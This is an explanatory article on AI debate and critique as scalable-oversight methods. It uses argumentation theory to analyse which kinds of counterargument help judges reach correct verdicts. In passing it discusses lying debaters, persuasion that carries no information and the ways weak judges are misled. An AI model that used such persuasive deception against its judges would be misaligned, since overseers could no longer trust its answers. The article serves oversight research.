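# Which kinds of counterargument help AI debate and critique find the truth

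## How AI debate and critique work, and what it means for an attack to track truth

AI debate and AI critique are methods of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors and whose work the supervisors cannot fully check. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. A second model, the critic, looks for flaws in the answer. When two models defend rival answers, each is called a debater. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right.

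The need for debate and critique comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, gets a score for each and shifts toward those that scored well. Much useful work has no answer key, so a judge has to score the outputs, and a judge who mistakes bad answers for good ones trains the model to produce more bad answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asks how people can supervise a system on a task they couldn't do themselves.

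Suppose a coding model submits a change to a program and says, "This patch fixes the bug, because all 40 tests pass." The conclusion is that the patch fixes the bug, and the stated premise is that all 40 tests pass. The argument also needs a hidden premise, one it relies on without stating, that at least one test runs the program under the conditions that triggered the bug. The inference is the step from passing tests to a working fix. If nobody wrote a test for the bug, all 40 tests could pass and the bug could remain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a real example of inadequate tests. Transcripts of debates on a set of programming problems revealed cases where the tests did not match what the problem asked for, and the team built a corrected set. A critic could attack the conclusion, a premise or the inference, and these attacks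 may not be equally good at moving a judge toward the right verdict.

### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when a machine does them well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, which someone must then point out, and so on. The paper proposes debate as a way to continue this exchange until it reaches something the person can check.

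In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, instructed, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each agent plays to win. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, because an opponent will expose anything else. "AI Safety via Debate" treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

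"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, without listing every consideration about beaches and climate, and an agent who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The paper argues that if both sides pick their strongest move at each point, this one line is evidence about the whole tree, just as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

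Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea more precise. If the judge is a fast program H that receives one model's argument x about a question q, it can settle any question of the form "there is an x that H(q, x) accepts." If a critic then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts," so the first model needs an argument that survives every possible attack. Adding more turns extends the range of questions H can settle, up to the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

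Counting the prime numbers below some huge number shows what the critic contributes. The proposer states a total for the whole range and for each half. If the total is false, at least one half is false too, and the critic names it. The proposer then splits that half, and the critic picks again. After enough rounds a single number remains, and the judge can test that number without checking the whole count.

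The theorem makes the strong assumption of perfect play. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the 2018 scheme relied on an honest debater able to simulate exponentially many steps of computation. They designed protocols in which the honest debater only needs to simulate a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly.

Irving and colleagues tested the claim itself only in a toy experiment. A weak image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying agent each committed to a label and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. The lying agent could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them, so the result is more about selecting evidence than about argument. For the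 full version of debate, Irving and colleagues worried that people may cling to what they already believe, and that training a model to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They also want the judge to rule against a debater if any one of its arguments is refuted. This keeps debates short, but it works badly when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case. In those cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that a critic can attack only the overstated ones.

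### The protocols

In the 2018 game, agents choose what to defend, but many later experiments assign the sides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, took questions with one right and one wrong answer, assigned one answer to each of two debaters, and let them argue for three rounds before the judge chose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, limited each turn to 100 words and asked judges for their opinion before and after the debate, to separate what they learned from it from what they already believed. If sides are assigned in the patch example, one model argues that the bug is gone and another that it remains, so one of them must argue for something false.

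A proposer-critic protocol removes that obligation. The proposer writes its own answer and the critic responds to it. Versions differ in what the critic may say and how it is rewarded. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic first declares whether it agrees or disagrees, and both models can win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in both roles against a fixed, weaker judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange; the proposer received the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic received 1 − r. Under that rule, a critic facing a correct answer is rewarded only for votes against that answer.

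The shortest form is the one-off critique, which consists of an answer, a critique and a verdict. It has no reply turn, in which the proposer could respond to the critique (many papers call this turn a rebuttal). Elasky and colleagues saw no measurable change in the judges' verdicts when they dropped the reply turns, although the 2018 claim implies that replies should matter, since critics can lie too and without a reply nobody is there to refute them.

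Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, the judge may ask it questions, and there is no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the protocol to a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, and likens it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer in everyday use. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this version shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it prefers, is the fairer test.

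Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so many experiments approximate it with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of its turn and a selector keeps the one that looks most likely to win. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues kept the most persuasive of four versions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, used the judge's scores to select among answers, critiques and replies. Best-of-N sampling shows roughly how training to win would change a model's behavior. But it selects separately for each question, so it cannot reveal a trick that a trained model would learn to use on every question.

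Experiments also differ in what the judge lacks. In reading-comprehension debates, the debaters can see an article that the judge cannot, so an attack can succeed by quoting it. A judge who cannot open the test files for a program is in the same position. In mathematics or programming, the judge can usually see everything but lacks the ability to assess it, like someone who reads all 40 tests and still cannot tell whether they cover the failing case. This is closer to the situation that worries people about very capable models. Hidden-article debates may provide more evidence about fetching facts than about checking arguments.

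### What the experiments measure

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the most common measure, but it is easy to misread. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the model picks its answer freely and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time in their check on school mathematics, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate without providing any supervision.

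Class-balanced scores guard against that. An F1 score for a class, say "wrong answers," is high only if the judge finds most of the wrong answers and is mostly right when it calls an answer wrong. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues chose it because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four kinds of verdict:

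(right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth.

Arcadia Alignment treats the proposer's accuracy after training as the final measure, and judge accuracy as a step toward it, because developers would normally deploy the proposer's answers without a debate. A proposer may improve even under a judge who makes many mistakes, provided that better answers still win more often than worse ones.

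Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues and *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, all use "false positive" to mean that a judge accepted a wrong answer. But when applied to a critic, the term suggests an objection to a right answer. "Wrongly accepted answer" avoids this confusion. Such answers made up roughly 60–65% of the mistakes of the three best judges in *SLMJury*.

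### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

None of these measures isolates a single kind of attack. Doing that requires the attack's hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers it persuades the judge to reject, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers it persuades the judge to reject. An attack tracks truth when its hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, and the wider the gap, the better it tracks truth.

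Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, turns the two rates into a change of belief. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a judge starts out 70% sure that the patch works, and the critic uses an attack with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. If it persuades, the probability that the patch works should become

(0.70 × 0.15) ÷ (0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.105 ÷ 0.285 ≈ 37%.

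If the hit rate stays at 60% but the false-alarm rate rises to 55%, the same calculation gives 0.385 ÷ 0.565, or about 68%. A judge who knew the attack's record would barely change their estimate. This second attack persuades in 56.5% of all cases, against 28.5% for the first, so scoring a critic on wins would reward the second attack more, even though its wins carry almost no information.

Judges seldom know such records. They tend to act on whether an attack persuades them, and in that case the second attack does harm. The table shows how four simple judges would handle 1,000 answers, 700 of which are right.

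| Judge's rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 700 | 0 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 (by convention) |
| Flip a coin | 350 | 150 | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reject when the 60%/15% attack persuades | 595 | 180 | 77.5% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Reject when the 60%/55% attack persuades | 315 | 180 | 49.5% | 0.49 | 0.05 |

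Both attacks lead the judge to reject the same 180 wrong answers, but the second also leads it to reject 385 right ones, leaving the judge about as accurate as a coin flip. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a related score for whole protocols: how much more the judge believes a model arguing for the truth than one arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the honest model's answer a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest one's 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29. Persuasion without information also happens in practice. In the open consultancy experiments of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

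An accurate attack can also be a false alarm. Suppose the critic correctly says that none of the 40 tests covers the failing case, but the patch works anyway. If the objection leads the judge to reject the patch, the verdict is wrong, because the judge's task was to decide whether the bug was gone, not whether the argument was complete. The rates therefore depend on both the attack and the judge. A judge who runs the missing test will have a lower false-alarm rate than one who stops at the objection.

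The probability that the answer was right before the attack matters as much as the attack's success rates. Suppose the proposer is right 95% of the time. About 83% of the successes of an attack that works against 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones would then be against right answers, so a judge should still be 83% confident in the answer after the attack succeeds. As proposers get more accurate, a critic needs a lower false-alarm rate for its successes to be strong evidence that an answer is wrong.

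## Three places to attack an argument: conclusion, premises and inference

A critic who says "the patch is broken" claims more than one who says "your tests don't show that it works," because the second criticism can be true even if the patch works. A judge's response should therefore depend on which part of the argument the critic attacks, even when the critic is honest.

Philosophers and logicians studying defeasible reasoning named these differences long before anyone built AI critics. In defeasible reasoning, the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can remove the support. The step from 40 passing tests to a working patch is defeasible, unlike the step from "John was in Holland Park" to "John was in London", which is guaranteed because Holland Park is in London.

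### Pollock's two defeaters

In his 1987 article "Defeasible Reasoning," the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason. In his best-known example, someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red. If a friend who has examined the object says it is white, that is a reason to believe it is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater.

Suppose they learn instead that a red light is shining on the object. A red object would look red under that light, so they have no new reason to think it isn't red. But a white object would look red too, so its appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

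Let P be a reason to believe Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that Q is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that P might be true even if Q were false. For example, an object under a red light could easily look red without being red.

Some invented figures show how much this matters to a judge. Before seeing any test results, a judge thinks that the patch has a 70% chance of working. Good tests would pass 95% of working patches and 20% of broken ones, so when the tests pass, the probability rises to

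(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 92%.

Then the critic shows that the coding model generated the tests from the patch itself. These tests check that the program does whatever the patch makes it do, so they would pass about equally often whether or not the patch fixed the bug. The probability falls back to 70%, and the judge should still accept the patch. If the critic had shown the patched program crashing on the input from the original bug report, the probability would have fallen close to zero.

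A successful undercutting attack therefore returns the judge to what they believed before they heard the argument. It should change the verdict only if the argument was what persuaded them. But a defeater can also be evidence about the conclusion. If models that write careless tests also tend to write careless patches, the probability should fall somewhat below 70%.

### The three attacks in ASPIC+

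Pollock's two kinds of attack leave out the simplest objection, that a premise is false. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) adds it and defines all three attacks formally. ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying logics of argument. It represents an argument as a tree, with premises at the bottom and rules that lead step by step to a conclusion. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises. Some rules are strict, meaning deductive, and the rest are defeasible.

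Write −φ for the negation of a statement φ, and n(r) for the statement that rule r applies in the case at hand. Then:

- A undermines B if A concludes −φ, where φ is an ordinary premise of B.
- A rebuts B if A concludes −φ, where φ is the conclusion of a defeasible step in B.
- A undercuts B if A concludes −n(r), where r is a defeasible rule in B.

In the patch argument, the premise p is "all 40 tests pass," the conclusion f is "the patch fixes the bug," and the rule r leads from p to f.

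| Attack | Objection | What it denies | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The patched program crashes on the input from the bug report | f | All 40 tests pass |
| Undermining | The test runner skipped two of the tests | p | The patch works |
| Undercutting | The coding model generated the tests from the patch | n(r) | All 40 tests pass and the patch works |

Some logicians would add a hidden premise, such as "the tests are independent of the patch," and treat the undercutting attack as an attack on that premise.

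The same objection can become a different type of attack when the proposer says more. Modgil and Prakken give the example of someone who believes that John was in Holland Park one morning. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam around that time, which undermines the belief as a bare premise. The believer then explains that they saw John while jogging. Jan's report now contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step from seeing to believing, so it has become a rebutting attack, although Jan has said nothing new. It then emerges that John is suspected of a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This undercuts the step from Jan's testimony to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam. The objection "the runner skipped two tests" can also change type. It undermines the claim that all 40 tests passed if the proposer merely asserts it, and rebuts the claim if the proposer infers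 it from a log.

Researchers who count attacks by type need to allow for this, and for differences in how papers use the terms. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, use the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." They call "The lawn isn't wet at all" a rebuttal, although it attacks the premise, which ASPIC+ would call undermining. Their undercutting example, that the sprinkler ran overnight, fits Pollock's definition. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* uses "undercut" for an attack on an assumption, which is closer to undermining. Many AI debate papers call any reply turn a rebuttal, whatever it attacks.

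Researchers also disagree about which conclusions a rebutting attack may target. ASPIC+ allows such attacks only on the conclusions of defeasible steps. For example, being in Holland Park entails being in London, so someone with reason to doubt that John was in London must attack the claim that he was in Holland Park. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) names two rival systems, ASPIC− and ASPIC+D, that drop the restriction.

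The restriction affects how a proposer can answer a counterexample. Suppose a tester reports that the patched program crashed on the original input. The step from the report to the crash is defeasible, but the step from the crash to "the patch doesn't fix the bug" is deductive. Under the ASPIC+ rule, the proposer can't just cite the 40 passing tests against that conclusion. It has to dispute the crash, perhaps by arguing that the patch works and so the crash can't have happened. The reply sounds much weaker in that form, which seems a good reason for a judge to require it.

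### Which attacks have to be strong

An attack shows that two arguments conflict. ASPIC+ uses a second relation, defeat, to represent whether the attack succeeds. If argument A rebuts or undermines argument B, A defeats B unless A is strictly weaker than the part of B it attacks. If A undercuts B, A always defeats B, however strong B is.

Rebutting and undermining attacks set one reason against another on the same question, so it makes sense to weigh the two reasons. A user's vague memory that the program "still crashed once" is a reason to think the patch failed, but 40 careful tests may outweigh it. A complete log should outweigh a rumour that the runner skipped two tests.

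*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), a more technical paper by the same two authors, gives the case for exempting undercutting attacks. People may use a defeasible rule only as long as there is no acceptable argument that it doesn't apply. Eyesight is a very reliable guide to colour in ordinary light, but that reliability is no evidence about whether the light is ordinary today. Similarly, a long record of patches working when they pass their tests is little evidence that a patch works when a model generated the tests from the patch itself.

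A stronger rule can't defeat an undercutting attack, but the attack's premises must still be acceptable, and a successful attack on them can defeat it. For example, if the critic has no evidence that the model generated the tests from the patch, the proposer can dispute that claim. The exemption from stronger rules makes the reply very important, because when nobody answers, one unsupported claim about where the tests came from is enough to defeat a strong argument.

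Some attacks on premises and conclusions are also exempt from weighing. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* gives the example of a premise that holds only in the absence of evidence against it. If nobody has reported a skipped test, that could support the assumption that the runner skipped none. An acceptable argument that the runner did skip one would defeat this assumption without any weighing.

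Where arguments must be weighed, the last-link principle compares only their final defeasible steps, while the weakest-link principle also counts uncertain premises and earlier steps. Modgil and Prakken illustrate the difference with a professor who snores in a university library. One argument is that snoring is misbehaviour and people who misbehave lose access to the library. The other is that professors keep access. If the rule about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors, the professor loses access under the last-link principle. But they keep it under the weakest-link principle if counting snoring as misbehaviour is the weakest step.

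Last-link seems right to some writers for legal rules like these, because the conflict is between the two rules about access. The tutorial then gives a factual example with the same structure. Someone was born in Scotland, so they are probably Scottish, so they probably like whisky. But they also love fitness, so they probably don't like whisky. Here uncertainty about an early step should weaken the later steps, which favours weakest-link. Whether a patch works is also a factual question, so a judge who weighs the tests against a crash report should look for the least certain step on each side.

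### Attack graphs and reinstatement

In a real exchange, debaters answer attacks with counterattacks, and the judge needs to know which arguments still hold. The standard method comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. It ignores the content of the arguments and treats each one as a point in a graph, with an arrow from every argument to each argument it defeats. Dung's key idea is that a set of arguments defends a member if every argument that defeats the member is itself defeated by an argument in the set.

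Several rules for choosing a set build on this idea. The most cautious, grounded semantics, accepts only what it is forced to accept. The procedure is short:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Accept every argument whose defeaters are all now rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Anything left over is undecided.

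An argument that comes back in at step 3 is called "reinstated". The table applies the procedure to the patch debate, assuming that each new argument outweighs whatever it attacks.

| What enters the debate | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The test argument and the critic's three objections: crash, skipped tests, tests generated from the patch | All three objections | Test argument |
| The proposer replies that the tests are a month older than the patch | Crash; skipped tests; reply about age | Test argument; generated tests |
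| The proposer adds that the skipped tests ran in a later, complete run, and that the crash came from a machine with the old version | All three replies; test argument | All three objections |
| The critic shows that the machine had the patched version | Critic's new evidence; crash; replies about age and the later run | Reply about the old version; skipped tests; generated tests; test argument |

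The first reply is sound, but two other objections still defeat the test argument. The test argument is reinstated only when the proposer has answered all three. The critic then needs only one more successful move to defeat it again, since defeating the reply about the old version reinstates the crash objection. A one-off critique stops at the first row, where every objection stands because nobody has had a chance to answer it.

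Sometimes the procedure doesn't decide which argument wins. If the crash report and the test argument were equally strong, each would defeat the other. If the proposer had also answered the other objections, nothing else in the graph would break the tie, and grounded semantics would leave both arguments undecided. Preferred semantics, a more permissive rule, would give two acceptable sets, each containing one of the two arguments. A debate judge who had to pick a winner would need some other basis for the choice.

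Rejecting the test argument also doesn't show that the patch is broken. Only the crash is evidence of that. If the proposer rebutted the crash evidence but not the objection about generated tests, the judge would have no good argument for or against the patch, and would have to rely on how often the proposer's patches work.

The graph is also crude because each attack either succeeds or fails completely. Forty passing tests and ten satisfied users would probably persuade most people more than either alone, but a basic attack graph can't add them up. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about ruling against a debater after one refuted argument.

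### Defeater lists in safety engineering

Engineers already use defeaters in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough for its intended use. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects rectangles for claims to circles for evidence.

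The notation's dialectic extension lets a reviewer attach a claim that challenges part of the argument, support it with evidence, and mark a link as defeated. It has two kinds of defeater, with names that resemble Pollock's. Yu and colleagues describe a rebuttal defeater as a supported counterargument against all or part of another argument, and an undercutting defeater as additional facts that challenge all or part of it. On this description, either kind may target any part, so a reader can't tell from the label whether the problem lies in the conclusion, a premise or the inference.

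Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) built *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* from actual objections, which they call defeaters. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024, added their own team's work on small drones, and collected six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories. The last column below adds the nearest ASPIC+ attack for each example.

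| Category | Example about a drone | Nearest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | It gets a signal on the ground, which doesn't show that it will get one in the air | Undercutting |
| Contextual | Wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery | Rebutting |
| Evidence validity | Tests of the maximum safe wind speed left out turbulent winds | Undercutting |
| Requirements | The diagnostics don't check the communications system | Undercutting |
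| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup | Rebutting |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the communications | Rebutting |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle | Rebutting |

The taxonomy sorts defeaters by what causes the problem, so one category can contain several kinds of attack. Another example from the contextual category is a badly configured battery monitor that gives false readings. This undercuts the inference from the reading to the battery's charge, though the battery itself may be fine. A critic could use the seven categories to think of what might have gone wrong, and the three attacks to work out how it would affect the argument. The categories work as prompts, much like the critical questions that argumentation theorists attach to common patterns of reasoning.

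Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in their list overlap, that their sample is small, and that relying on published cases may miss new kinds of risk. They also warn that a fixed list could make reviewers less creative, and they leave testing with users to future work. At least one entry looks misplaced. Their example of the gambler's fallacy is the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well, but the fallacy is the belief that past results change the odds of independent events, such as coin tosses. A hundred good flights are evidence of safety, though not proof.

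Most of the defeaters in the taxonomy are "unless" clauses. An earlier case by the same team claimed that the battery charge was sufficient for the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." An engineer would find this useful to check before takeoff, but it only becomes an attack in the ASPIC+ sense when there is an argument that the monitor actually is uncalibrated. This matters for AI critics because a model can produce "unless" clauses about any answer, right or wrong. Without evidence that the condition holds, such clauses will tend to have similar hit and false-alarm rates.

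### How well models identify the attacks

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can work through these structures. It contains 1,440 generated problems across twelve tasks, and a symbolic ASPIC+ engine checks the answers. In defeat diagnosis, which has 120 problems, a model gets premises, rules and preferences, along with a claim that the arguments fail to justify. The model must say whether the claim is overruled or undecided, and find every point where the claim's support fails. For each point, it names the attacked part, the defeater and the kind of attack. In some problems, it must also explain why a defeater survives a counterattack.

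In one problem, the premises and rules have labels such as "fl4" and "so1," so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. The correct answer has three parts: an opposing premise undermines a premise, another rule undercuts an inference, and a third rule rebuts an intermediate conclusion. The model also has to notice a counterattack on the undercutting argument and recognize that it fails.

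An answer counts as fully correct only if every part is right. A separate score out of 100 gives partial credit, mostly for failure points with the right target, defeater and kind of attack. The table shows selected models, each at the highest reasoning setting the benchmark used for it.

| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8% | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.5% | 93.6 |
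| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.8% | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.0% | 92.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.8% | 69.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.0% | 64.0 |

The better models usually find most of the failure points but still get something wrong in 40–50% of problems. That may be good enough for a critic, since one real flaw can be reason to reject an answer. It is more worrying for a judge, because missing a single counterattack can reverse the outcome, as in the last row of the patch debate. In a sample of 1,878 failed diagnoses from open models, about 76% contained a wrong judgment and 22% left something out, while formatting was rarely the problem.

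Complexity hurts some models much more than others. GPT-OSS 120B fully solved 57.5% of the problems in the simplest third and none in the most complex third, while Qwen3.8 27B fell only from 60.0% to 42.5%. The rule for weighing arguments can also matter. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.3% of diagnosis problems under the weakest-link principle and 28.3% under last-link. The two sets contained different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap.

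These scores pool the three kinds of attack, so we can't tell from them whether models find undercutting attacks harder to recognise than the others. Deveci and colleagues also left out Claude and OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, and the best current models may do better. The problems spell out every premise and rule, whereas in an ordinary argument a model would first have to work out what the premises are and which rule connects them to the conclusion.

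The most relevant result for training critics may be that models were better at making attacks than at analysing them. In another ArgGYM task, a model has to change a set of arguments so that a justified claim becomes overruled. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort solved 98.3% of these problems, compared with 57.5% of the diagnosis problems. Training a much smaller model, Qwen3.5 4B, with the engine's verdicts as rewards widened the same gap. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on the six tasks that involve constructing a change, and from 16.4% to 26.6% on the six analysis tasks, which include diagnosis.

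## Critical questions as a checklist for critics

A critic that knows the difference between rebutting, undermining and undercutting attacks may still not know what to say about a particular answer. Argumentation theorists address this by collecting common patterns of defeasible reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and attaching to each a list of critical questions about the ways it can fail. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and the standard modern collection is the 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes* by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno.

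### Two schemes and the attacks they invite

One of the best-known schemes is argument from expert opinion. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, give it two premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in a field, and claim A belongs to that field.
- E asserts A.
- So it is plausible that A is true.

Suppose a proposer argues that a patch works because a database engineer says it does. For each of the scheme's six critical questions, the table gives an answer that would damage the argument and applies the ASPIC+ definitions to that answer.

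| Critical question | A damaging answer | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | She started the job last month | Undermining or undercutting |
| Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The bug is in the network code | Undermining |
| Does what E said imply A? | She only said that the patch "looks reasonable" | Undermining |
| Is E reliable? | She wrote the patch and wants to go home | Undercutting |
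| Do other experts agree? | Two colleagues say that the bug is still there | Rebutting, sometimes undercutting |
| Is there evidence for A? | Nobody has run the patched program | No clean fit |

Three of these questions are hard to classify. The question about credibility is one, because credibility comes in degrees. If the engineer knows very little, the premise that she is an expert is false. If she is merely inexperienced, the premise is true but supports the conclusion less strongly. An ASPIC+ undercutting attack can't express this weaker support, because it means that the rule doesn't apply at all.

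The question about other experts usually leads to a rebutting attack, since the two colleagues give the judge a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. But if engineers disagree about almost every patch of this kind, the attack is undercutting, because the problem is relying on any one engineer's opinion.

The question about evidence is the hardest to classify. A failed test would rebut the claim, but a lack of tests doesn't show that the patch is broken or contradict either premise. It undercuts the argument only if the engineer's opinion is worthless without a test. Otherwise, pointing it out is a sufficiency objection, a complaint that the argument doesn't prove enough, without identifying a false step.

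In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) use this version of the scheme for causal arguments: generally, if A happens, B happens; A is happening now; so B is happening now. A proposer might argue that crashes of this kind generally stop when a program checks its input, that the patched program checks its input, and that the crash will therefore stop. The scheme's critical questions include how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors could interfere.

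An attack on the generalisation undermines the argument, because the scheme lists the generalisation as a premise. If the generalisation were written as a defeasible rule instead, the same objection would undercut the argument. Pointing to an interfering factor normally undercuts the argument, but finding a second bug that causes the same crash also rebuts it, because the second bug is a reason to expect the crash to continue.

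So a critic can use a critical question to decide where to look, and the type of attack depends on what the critic finds there. The argumentation researcher Bart Verheij, whose work Gordon and colleagues discuss, sorted the questions into four groups: those about whether a premise holds, exceptions, conditions for using the scheme properly, and arguments for the opposite conclusion. He thought the questions about premises were redundant because anyone can ask whether a premise is true.

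Answering every critical question well doesn't establish the conclusion. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, accept that the lists are not exhaustive and that other considerations may still count against a claim. Lumer, in *Walton’s Argumentation Schemes*, objects that many of the schemes are fallacious from an epistemological standpoint. Both points matter for a judge that might accept any answer that survives the checklist, but not much for a critic that only needs ideas about where to look.

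### Who has to answer the question

Suppose the critic asks whether the engineer is biased but offers no evidence that she is. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what such a question does. Under the shifting-burden theory, the argument fails until the proposer answers well, so the judge should disregard the engineer's opinion until then. The backup-evidence theory gives the question no force until the critic supports it with some evidence.

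Neither theory works well for every question. If asking were always enough, a critic could defeat any appeal to an expert just by asking whether the expert is biased. But if critics always needed evidence, one who asked what the engineer said would first have to show that she didn't say what the proposer reported, even though the proposer could settle the matter by quoting her.

Walton and Godden report a way to divide critical questions into two kinds. Some ask about an argument's unstated assumptions, and these automatically shift the burden of proof back to the proposer. Others contain an allegation, and whoever asks one should supply a reason to believe it. For example, "Is she biased?" has force only if there is some reason to think she is.

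Carneades, a mathematical model of argument that its designers also implemented as software, builds this distinction into the argument. It turns critical questions into extra premises and sorts all premises into three kinds.

| Kind of premise | If nobody raises it | If the critic only asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The proposer must support it | The proposer must support it |
| Assumption | The judge takes it as true | The proposer must support it |
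| Exception | The judge takes it not to hold | The judge still takes it not to hold |

Gordon and colleagues illustrate the ordinary premise with a contract dispute. A plaintiff claims that there is a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. The reasoning is fine, but under Dutch civil law he must give evidence, such as witness testimony, for the offer and the acceptance. If he does and the defendant stays silent, the court must accept that both took place.

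An assumption is different from the absence of an exception, although the two can sound alike. The proposer would rather not have to prove either "the engineer has looked at the patch" or "the engineer isn't lying". It seems reasonable to make the proposer support the first on request, since it is easy to check and the engineer's opinion is worth little without it. Treating the second as an assumption would force every proposer to prove that every source is honest. Someone has to decide whether each statement is an assumption or the absence of an exception, and that decision can determine the outcome of the debate.

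Walton and Godden hold that once the proposer has answered, the burden can return to the critic, who must show why the answer is unsatisfactory. This is meant to stop a critic from following every answer with another question, so that questioning ends when one side can't meet its burden.

### When questions cost nothing

People who ask pointless questions in a meeting lose time and reputation. A model loses almost nothing by generating all six expert-opinion questions for every argument that cites an expert, whether or not anything is wrong with the argument.

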